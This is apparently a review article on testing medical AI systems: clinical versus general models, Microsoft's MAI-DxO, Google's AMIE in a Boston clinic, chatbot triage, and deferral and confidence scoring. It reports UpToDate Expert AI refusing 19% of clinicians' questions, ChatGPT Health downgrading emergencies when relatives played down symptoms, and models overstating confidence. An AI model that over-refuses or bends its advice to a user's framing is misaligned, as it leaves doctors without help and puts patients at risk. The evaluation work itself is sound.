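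Their test had three parts. The first used 500 MedQA exam questions, and the second used the 500 HealthBench conversations. According to EMARKETER, Gemini led on the exam questions with 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The team added the third part after peer reviewers of the first version objected to its reliance on public tests. The *Peer Review File* (2026), which *Nature Medicine* published with the article, contains the reviewers' criticisms and the team's replies.

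For this third part, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own secure version of GPT during their work. Twelve American physicians, three per answer, rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The researchers also included the AI summary that appears above Google's search results, as a free alternative.

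| System | HealthBench | Real questions (mean, 1–4) | Notes about a safety-critical omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 4 |
| Google AI Overview | – | 3.27 | 8 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 12 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 3 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They often disagreed on an answer's exact score (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 to 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two ratings of the same answer were usually within a point of each other.

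The team found no significant difference between the systems in how often physicians flagged an answer as harmful or as containing invented facts. But with only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare errors. UpToDate Expert AI refused to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. Refusing a risky question can be safer than answering it badly, but it leaves the doctor without help from the tool.

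The last column of the table comes from comments that physicians could add to low scores. The researchers sorted 101 of these comments by type of error. Incomplete content came up 55 times and safety-critical omissions 33 times, compared with 20 for factual errors and four for invented or unsupported claims. These counts are rough, because comments were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards. The counts also exclude refusals, which probably helps explain UpToDate's low count. Still, the pattern matches NOHARM's finding that omissions are a bigger problem than errors in what a system says.

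### Why the studies disagree

The teams asked different kinds of question. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a general model their questions, so the sample may lean towards questions that suit such a model. NOHARM requires a complete plan for a case that a primary care doctor found difficult enough to send to a specialist. Retrieval may help more with such plans, because guidelines list the tests and follow-up that a quick answer tends to omit.

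The NYU physicians also rated clarity, which is not part of NOHARM's scoring. OpenEvidence got its lowest rating, 2.84, for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, thinks such a broad rating favours general models because they write more fluently (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

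The comparison also depended on how the researchers accessed each system. Their software sent questions directly to the general models, but they found no public API (a connection that lets one program query another) for the clinical tools, so they entered the same questions by hand on the tools' websites. A website may add hidden instructions or shorten answers. One reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the researchers declined because doctors see those differences in practice.

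The clinical tools answered the exam and HealthBench questions between September and November 2025, while the general models answered them in February 2026. Both clinical tools answered the real questions in February, which makes that part of the study fairer. The study compared tools that retrieve from selected medical sources with general models that could search the open web throughout, so it doesn't show that retrieval is useless.

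For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues asked several companies for API access to their clinical tools and tested some other products by hand. A company that expected a poor score had reason to refuse, so the tools in the automated tests may be better than average. LiSA, the top scorer on NOHARM, was not in the NYU study, so differences between products could partly explain the results. Instructions also affected the comparison. General models did best on NOHARM when the researchers told them to be thorough. Clinical tools needed no such instruction, probably because their developers had already written one.

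Both teams used AI models as graders. For HealthBench, the NYU team first used one OpenAI model. After a reviewer objected, they switched to a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models whose answers they were comparing. The reviewer thought this was better but still circular, and the team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as its main evidence. NOHARM also used general models, both to grade answers automatically and to suggest the actions on its list. Such graders may give higher scores to answers written in their own style, which would favour general models, so this bias is unlikely to explain why the specialised tools came out ahead.

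The interests that NOHARM's researchers declared are also mostly with companies that develop general models. Wu is a paid consultant for Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, and Rodman and Goh report consulting as visiting researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. These ties give the researchers no obvious motive to favour clinical tools, though they don't prove the study unbiased.

### OpenEvidence's complaint

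OpenEvidence publicly accused the NYU study's researchers of bias and poor methods, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. Spichak reports that the company also wrote to the editors of *Nature Medicine* to demand a retraction and a public apology.

One complaint is that the general models may have been trained on the answers to MedQA and HealthBench. The peer reviewers had raised the same problem, and it weakens the first two parts of the study. It doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, which the hospital had never made public. The general models also did better on those.

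The company also alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest. It says the researchers had asked for API access to power the hospital's own medical AI, a potential competitor, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests under institutional and journal policies. Even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't explain why twelve physicians who didn't know which system they were rating preferred the general models. But a conflict could have influenced the choice of questions, which outsiders can't fully check because the team released only a sample. UpToDate also criticized the sample as "limited" and "non-reproducible". Publishing all the questions would let others repeat the study, but it would also let developers train on them.

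A later paper, posted before peer review, found OpenEvidence ahead. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, the study used real questions from OpenEvidence's users, and specialists in the relevant fields graded the answers. Spichak notes that none of the researchers belonged to the company, but that OpenEvidence helped design and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Each of these two studies took its real questions from users of one kind of system and found that kind better. This may be because doctors ask each system the questions it handles well. OpenEvidence's involvement in the later study is another reason to wait for an independent test.

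The right choice may depend on the task. Rodman, one of the senior researchers behind NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a difficult case to a general model. For emergencies, how a system errs may matter more than its average score. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. In the paper's own test, OpenEvidence tended towards caution. A cautious tool sends some patients to hospital unnecessarily, but that is usually less dangerous than keeping a patient like Mrs Keller at home.

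None of this is decisive evidence against scaling, because a better general model could also improve the specialised tools built on it. But the NOHARM results suggest that what a developer builds around the model can affect safety as much as the choice of model.

### Models that review one another

A hospital could also have one model check another's work. Wu and colleagues tested this with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in three arrangements. In self-review, a model writes a plan and then revises it. In a chain, a second model revises the first one's plan. In a parallel arrangement, several models write plans separately and another combines them. Each later model received everything the earlier ones had read and written.

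When the strongest model reviewed last, the combination scored higher and made fewer potentially severe errors than the best model working alone. With the same final reviewer and number of steps, reviewing another model's plan raised the score by an average of 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

Adding models didn't always help, because gains depended on a strong final reviewer. Wu and colleagues warn that combining models without regard to their order or strength can make the advice worse. The last model decides what goes into the final plan, so a weak one can delete a sound recommendation or fail to use a better model's correction. Three models with a poor final reviewer may therefore give worse advice than the best of the three alone. The benefits of this kind of checking depend partly on scaling,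 because a better general model makes a better final reviewer.

The test also gave every model the same written case, so a review couldn't supply facts missing from the notes, such as Mrs Keller's sore calf. A hospital would have to repeat its tests whenever a developer replaced one of the models, since last year's strongest reviewer might no longer be the right model to do the final review.

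## Does skill on written cases carry over to patients?

A written case usually contains facts that somebody has already found, such as Mrs Keller's sore calf. With a patient, a system has to find those facts itself, decide which tests are worth their cost, and revise its diagnosis when a result doesn't fit. Most research on these skills uses simulated patients, though a clinic in Boston has tried one system with real patients.

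### Paying for each fact

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which gives a general-purpose model the roles of doctors on a panel, has to ask for nearly everything it learns about a patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested its first version on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. In their test, a doctor or an AI system starts each case with only two or three sentences about the patient. One case starts with a 29-year-old woman who is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

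A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a fact only when the player asks for it. It refuses vague requests, so a player has to name a particular test, such as a specific blood test. Players often wanted tests that the original doctors had never ordered. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result wasn't available, but players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so the team had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

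Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. The grader agreed well with physicians who checked a sample (a kappa of 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for diagnoses made by doctors). Each run of questions costs $300, the assumed price of a visit, and test prices come from a large American health system's 2023 list.

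MAI-DxO works through a case by having a single language model take five roles. The first lists the three most likely illnesses, with a probability for each, and updates the list after every finding. The second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those illnesses. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it. The fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After the roles debate, the panel asks a question, orders a test or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

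For Mrs Keller, suppose the panel starts with a 50% chance of a COPD flare-up, 30% for an embolism and 20% for pneumonia. Suppose also that 40% of patients with an embolism have a sore calf, compared with 5% of the others. These figures are invented. If she says that her calf hurts, the probability of an embolism becomes:

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.155, or about 77%

The answer to a single question has made an embolism the most likely diagnosis, up from second, and justified a CT scan. If she had said her calf was fine, the probability of an embolism would have fallen only to about 21%, so the panel would still have needed to keep looking for a clot. Asking about a cough would have helped much less, since all three illnesses can cause one.

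In a similar published example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered a poison from inside the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis, for $795 in total. A real patient might have denied it, but the Gatekeeper honestly answers any specific question.

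In this first version, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel and a budget, it reached 79.9% for about $2,400. When several panels worked on each case and another combined their answers, accuracy rose to 85.5% for $7,184. So the panel mostly saved money, and the extra accuracy came from running it repeatedly.

### The version in *Science*

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a peer-reviewed version with newer models, a second set of cases and another comparison with doctors. MAI-DxO, now running on GPT-5, diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, against 36.1% for generalist doctors, according to the abstract quoted in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On the cases of 325 emergency patients admitted to a hospital, it scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

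Most of that accuracy comes from the general-purpose model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple instruction scored 78.9% on the journal cases, at an estimated $8,400 per case. The panel added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000 per case. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to accuracy or cost. A Microsoft spokesperson said that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest accuracy possible on a test.

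Weaker models gained more from the panel. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rose from 46.4% alone to nearly 69% with the panel. GPT-5 did better than that without a panel, so for this task changing the model helped more than changing the procedure.

Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 72% alone on the journal cases, below its predecessor, GPT-5, and nearly 87% with the panel. On the emergency cases it scored about 85% either way. If the figures are right, the newer model was worse at gathering information on its own, at least with a short instruction, and a hand-designed procedure more than made up for the loss. A hospital that replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 and changed nothing else could have ended up with less accurate diagnoses in puzzling cases.

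The cost figures are harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors'. At that ratio, if the panel cut GPT-5's cost from $8,400 to about $5,400, the doctors would have spent at least $10,800 per case, but in the 2025 version they spent $2,963. The two reports probably describe different settings of the system or different cases. All the figures are also estimates from price lists, so they leave out the pain of a biopsy or an overnight wait for a scan.

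### Doctors without colleagues

The doctors in these comparisons worked under restrictions they wouldn't face in a hospital. For the first version, Microsoft recruited 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not use search engines, chatbots or any other online source, because the journal's answers are on the internet. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and got 19.9% right. The best doctor got 41% right.

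The *Science* study relaxed this rule for some doctors. Those who could look things up scored 36%, compared with 22% for those who couldn't. That 14-point difference is several times what the panel added to GPT-5.

Even the doctors with references had no colleagues to consult. The journal chooses cases because they are hard and instructive, and in practice a family doctor would send such a patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team. One generalist may be the fair comparison for a village clinic with no specialist within reach, but the study has no comparison suited to a teaching hospital.

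Nobody in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the first version of the test couldn't measure false alarms. A system that tends to suggest rare diseases would do well on it, but in a general practice it might send many patients with ordinary headaches for brain scans.

The emergency cases are closer to daily work, but they are a selected group too. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes 488 records. Microsoft used 163 for development and 325 for the published results. All the patients had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and none went straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed the official diagnosis in 71 cases and corrected 13 of them, or 18%. If the other cases had errors at a similar rate, dozens of official diagnoses would be wrong, and a score of 80% might understate or overstate how often the system was right.

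Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The system would get its information from patients, who can forget or misunderstand things, instead of from the Gatekeeper. But the study wouldn't show whether following the system's advice makes patients healthier.

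### Early lists and late answers

To order the right test, a system needs a good differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain the facts so far. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested leading models on successive stages of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse on the differential. M3 Global Research reports that the models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early, while several were still possible, and that the researchers judged them unready to make decisions alone.

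A correct final diagnosis can hide this weakness. If an evaluation supplies the CT result regardless of what the model proposed, the model can name Mrs Keller's embolism at the end even though its first list contained only COPD and pneumonia. In an emergency department, doctors working from that first list might have ordered an X-ray and inhalers but no CT scan.

Rao's team summed up each model's performance with the area of a polygon, with one corner for each of five parts of reasoning. If the axes are evenly spaced, the area as a share of the maximum is:

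(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) ÷ 5

where *a* to *e* are the five scores, each between 0 and 1. A model with 0.9 on four parts and 0.3 on the differential would get 0.59. A model with 0.78 on every part has the same average and would get 0.61. The two totals are almost equal, though only the first model has a serious weakness, so anyone choosing a model would need the five separate scores.

These results are compatible with the emergency-department experiment with o1, in which the model's lead over two doctors was largest at triage. Both the model and the doctors did worse at triage than later on, but the difference was larger for the doctors. A system can beat doctors at listing possible diagnoses early on and still leave out the illness that matters.

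MAI-DxO's third role is meant to keep the panel from committing to a diagnosis too early. In cases where the panel and o3 alone disagreed, Nori and colleagues found that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 tended to stay with its first impression. They picked these cases by hand, so the finding is more an explanation of the results than a measurement. The panel's small effect on GPT-5 suggests that newer models may already do some of this checking on their own, or that the emergency cases seldom required it.

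### Treatment over several visits

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises two June 2026 *Nature* studies of systems that diagnose and plan treatment.

The first concerns Google's AMIE, a conversational system that Google has also tested with a doctor signing off and as an aid to cardiologists. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues compared it with 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios from five medical specialities. AMIE reasons about the disease's progress and the patient's response to treatment, and checks its plans against clinical guidelines and official lists of medicines. Overall, its management reasoning was as good as the physicians', and its choices of tests and treatments were more precise and followed the guidelines more closely. On a separate set of questions about medicines, it scored higher than the physicians on the difficult questions.

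Part of this advantage follows from the design of the test. The researchers based the scenarios on British guidelines, AMIE consults guidelines as it works, and its plans earned credit for following them. Following guidelines usually helps patients, so this is a real strength. But a guideline on clots recommends an anticoagulant without accounting for Mrs Keller's fresh wound and sore stomach. The test also stopped at the written plan, and no patient took the drugs.

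The second system, MIRA, comes from Jakob Kather's group. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues gave it access to an isolated electronic record system and more than 500 real emergency cases. MIRA interviews a patient played by another AI, whose answers follow the history in the real notes. It can then order tests, prescribe drugs, schedule procedures and arrange admission, choosing from over 85,000 options. Its average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for six physicians from different specialities.

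MIRA's task is closer to an emergency doctor's work than a quiz is, because MIRA has to turn its reasoning into orders that a hospital could carry out. But the 87.8% figure measures its diagnoses, not its prescriptions. The simulated patient's answers are also limited to the written notes, so a better question from MIRA couldn't reveal a symptom that the notes left out.

The doctors' scores vary far more between these studies than the machines' do.

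| Simulated cases | AI system | Doctors | Who the doctors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 version | 79.9–85.5% (MAI-DxO) | 19.9% | Generalists without reference material |
| Journal cases, *Science* version | 83.2% (MAI-DxO) | 36.1% | Generalists with reference material |
| Emergency admissions, *Science* version | 80.3% (MAI-DxO) | 46.8% | Generalists with reference material |
| Emergency cases | 87.8% (MIRA) | 78.1% | Six physicians from several specialities |

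The AI systems' lead shrinks from at least 60 points to about 10. The cases and grading also differ, so the choice of doctors can't explain the whole change. But a claim that a system is "four times" as accurate as doctors depends heavily on which doctors took the test and what resources they could use.

### One hundred patients in Boston

AMIE is also the system the Boston clinic tried on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which ran from April to November 2025 at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. This version of AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without further medical training. The researchers adapted it through instructions and a fixed order of conversation.

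Patients with urgent appointments exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE began with the reason for the visit, then chose questions based on the possible illnesses and the information still missing. It summarised the patient's account for them to correct before suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received a summary and the full transcript. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers kept for analysis and did not show to patients or doctors.

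A physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to step in if somebody might come to harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's advice might be clinically harmful, or if the patient wanted to stop. Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

One hundred patients completed a conversation with AMIE, and 98 of them went to their appointment. No conversation had to be stopped. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors noted one invented statement and clarified clinical points in five cases. Libnanews' article *AMIE* reports that a clinician judged one conversation somewhat harmful because AMIE had mentioned lymphoma, a cancer, as a possibility, which might have frightened the patient.

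Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and first in 56%. The 90% figure is the relevant one for a tool that prepares a doctor for an appointment, while the 56% figure would be relevant for a tool that acted on its own first choice.

Three evaluators per case also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the doctors without knowing whose they were. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses, or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, expected this because AMIE could not open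 the medical record, or see or examine the patient, and the doctors knew how their own clinic worked.

This fits Singhal's argument that models mainly lack context. But the study doesn't test that argument, because nobody gave AMIE the record to see whether its plans improved. Some facts, such as a three-week queue for a particular scanner, may also never be entered in a record.

Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that the doctors received AMIE's transcript and list before they saw the patient. They could have adopted AMIE's good ideas, which would make the two look alike. The clinic's doctors also often made the final diagnosis, so it could also reflect AMIE's influence. AMIE's accuracy tended to be even higher when the diagnosis rested only on the doctor's judgment than when a test or a specialist had confirmed it. This may be because such illnesses are simpler, or because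 some doctors agreed with a list they had just read. Accuracy was still high in the 46 patients with a confirming test, where such influence matters least.

The doctors returned questionnaires for 60 of the 98 appointments and had read AMIE's report before 44 of those 60. They said the report had helped them prepare for 33 of the 44, and that it might have changed what they did in 25. Some said they spent less of the appointment collecting facts and more of it checking them, which left time for decisions. The study had no control group of patients with ordinary appointments, so it can't show whether anyone received better care.

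The study's patients also don't represent everyone who needs a doctor. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health problems. The patients spoke English, held the conversation on a computer rather than a phone, and had only one main complaint. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom are over 60. Mrs Keller, who is 72 and short of breath, would have gone to the emergency department.

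### What a clean record can prove

Zero safety stops in 100 conversations is a good result for a first study, but it says little about rare harm. If each patient independently has a probability *p* of suffering a serious event, the chance that *n* patients all avoid one is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that seriously harmed 1% of patients would still have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a 100-patient test with no serious harm.

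To find the highest rate that remains compatible with a clean record, set the expression equal to 5%. This gives the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 100 patients has a serious event, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 2.95%. For *n* patients with no events, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 patients without an event (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 gives 2,995). If one patient had a serious event, they would need about 4,750 in total to support the same claim.

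| Patients without a serious event | Highest true rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The Boston study took about eight months to reach 100 patients. At that pace, one clinic would need about 20 years to reach 3,000, though 30 similar clinics could do it in eight months. Having a physician watch each conversation would make this expensive. The need for supervision would also decline slowly, because the early results can't justify removing it.

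The calculation assumes that someone notices each event. The supervisors could see distress and dangerous advice, but they couldn't always know when AMIE had overlooked an illness. AMIE's list omitted the final diagnosis for about ten patients, and none of these conversations was stopped. Most of those omissions may have been harmless, but we can't determine this from the number of safety stops.

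The number of patients can also make a test look harder than it was. Suppose only two of the 100 had an illness that would have been dangerous to miss, which is plausible when staff have already sent emergencies elsewhere. AMIE then had only two chances to miss one. If it caught both, its true miss rate for such illnesses could still be as high as 78% by the same formula. Measuring how often a system misses embolisms requires enough patients who have them, and a general clinic sees very few.

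Peter Brodeur, one of the study's lead researchers, said in a press release quoted by TechTarget that the results provide a foundation for trials to discover "when human-on-the-loop workflows may be appropriate". The results justify a larger supervised study, but they don't show how often AMIE would harm patients if it were used unsupervised.

### When the patient runs the conversation

AMIE conducts the interview, but with an ordinary chatbot the patient often decides what to mention and when to stop. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this situation in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama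 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use any source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

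People left out details that the model needed, even though they had the scenario in front of them. Models often mentioned a relevant condition among other suggestions, but people didn't always include it in their final answer. A higher score on written cases would not have fixed either problem, because the models already scored almost 95%.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more follow-up questions. Those questions could draw out some of the missing details, as AMIE's interviews suggest. The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness. People with real symptoms know more about them and care more about the answer, but they may be frightened, embarrassed or in pain. AMIE's patients had an easier task, since they only had to answer questions and a doctor did the rest.

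Chatbots can also make mistakes that aren't the user's fault. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), also in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave OpenAI's health chatbot complete written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. They wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, for 960 answers. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of the true emergencies.

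The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) or failing breathing to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. When a friend or relative in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Mrs Keller's husband might play down her symptoms by saying that her lungs have always been bad.

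OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps improving the model. The first point is fair, because in a real conversation the chatbot can ask about breathing or blood sugar before it answers. The error rate is also uncertain, because the 960 answers come from only 60 cases, few of them clear emergencies. But the test included facts that real users may leave out, and Bean's results suggest that ordinary use can be harder than a written case. The chatbot's advice could therefore be either better or worse in typical use than in the study.

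## Can a system tell which cases to hand to a doctor?

Case allocation, the form of role separation that removes the doctor from some cases, depends on a system whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. If ChatGPT Health's confidence had been lower when it underestimated an emergency, a clinic could have let it handle the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones to a doctor.

### The arithmetic of deferral

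Under a deferral rule, the system gives each answer a confidence score and the hospital sets a threshold. The system acts on answers that score at or above the threshold and passes the other cases to a doctor. A higher threshold means more work for doctors but, if higher-scoring answers are more often correct, fewer errors among the cases the system keeps.

Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. It keeps the 700 cases it is surest of and gets 679 right, or 97%. Its other 221 correct answers fall among the 300 deferred cases, so it would have been right in about 74% of those. If doctors get 80% of the 300 right, the total rises to 679 + 240 = 919, or 91.9%. If they get 70% right, it falls to 889, or 88.9%. In general:

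change in accuracy = share deferred × (doctors' accuracy on the deferred cases − the model's accuracy on the same cases)

Deferral therefore raises accuracy only if doctors do better than the model on the cases they receive. Their average accuracy isn't enough to show this, because cases that are hard for the model may be hard for doctors too. A doctor who is right about 85% of all patients might be right about only 65% of these 300.

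The 21 errors among the 700 kept cases matter most for safety because no doctor sees them. Suppose ten of the model's 100 original errors were dangerous, and its confidence in those ten was no lower than in its other answers. The model would, on average, keep seven of them and pass three to a doctor.

### Doctors who know that the model has deferred

The calculation assumes that doctors treat a deferred case as they would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read cases of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of them, or none. An AI system rated the likelihood of each illness separately. About half of the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to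 you" in place of every wrong rating and a few correct ones.

For the illnesses that the AI had mostly rated wrongly, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. That fell to 50% when they saw the AI's ratings and to 55% when the AI withheld its rating and deferred to them. Deferring therefore recovered some of the lost accuracy. But after a deferral, clinicians failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Some may have taken the deferral as a sign that the illness was absent, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that they knew it wasn't.

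Experience with decision-support tools may help. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by only 2 points among those who had, although the second group also included more physicians.

If the doctors in the worked example lost the same seven points of accuracy, they would get 73% of the deferred cases right instead of 80%. Overall accuracy would be 89.8%, slightly worse than the model alone. This is only an illustration, because the seven-point drop in the study could be due to chance. On the other hand, the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong rating, which no real system can do.

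### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which can be done with any chatbot. However, a 2026 review by Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, reports that models tend to overstate their confidence.

A hospital can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies out of ten name an embolism, the score is 80%. According to Barone and colleagues, this worked better than stated confidence in some analyses, but repeated answers can share the same mistake. If the notes omit Mrs Keller's sore calf, all ten replies might name COPD. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) uses a similar signal for prescribing. It combines the prescriptions a model proposes under successive versions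 of its instructions, and treats strong agreement as a reason not to defer.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to multiple-choice medical questions. They set aside 30% of the questions for calibration. For each of these, they subtracted the probability that the model gave the correct answer from 1, then found the threshold that covered 90% of the results. For a new question, the set includes every answer that falls within the threshold. The method guarantees that:

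P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate that the user accepts, in this case 10%.

Suppose the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 0.2 in 90% of the calibration cases. For Mrs Keller, it gives a COPD flare-up 0.60, an embolism 0.25, pneumonia 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Her set contains COPD and embolism, the two diagnoses that reach 0.2. A hospital that acted only on sets with one diagnosis would send her to a doctor.

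The guarantee assumes that new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients, which roughly means that both groups come from the same population. It also applies to the average over all patients, not specifically to those the system keeps. Suppose the system keeps 600 of 1,000 patients because their sets contain only one diagnosis, and 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right diagnosis. If all 100 misses are among the 600, the system is wrong about one in six of the patients it keeps, and the guarantee still holds. It could hold even if the sets missed every embolism, as long as fewer than 10% of patients had one.

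Machcha and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when sets were larger, so a large set is a useful warning. But removing essential facts from the questions changed the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. This makes uncertainty a poor guide to which cases need a doctor when facts are missing. The method also needs the probabilities behind each answer, which OpenAI did not disclose for its reasoning models.

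Finally, a system can learn its scores from clinicians' past verdicts. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used GPT-5-mini to sort the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For every change of drugs, the model decided whether the patient had started a new line of treatment. The system then estimated the chance of error from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions:

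chance of error = (decisions overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (decisions checked + 4)

If the starting estimate is 50% and one of 16 decisions is overturned, the estimate becomes 3/20, or 15%. As verdicts accumulate, the starting estimate matters less. In simulations, clinicians reviewed the patients with the lowest scores first, until only 5% of all patients had an uncorrected error.

| How the system chose patients for review | Share of patients reviewed to reach 5% |
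|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |
| Clinicians' past verdicts | 44.6% |
| The model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Random choice | 81.9% |

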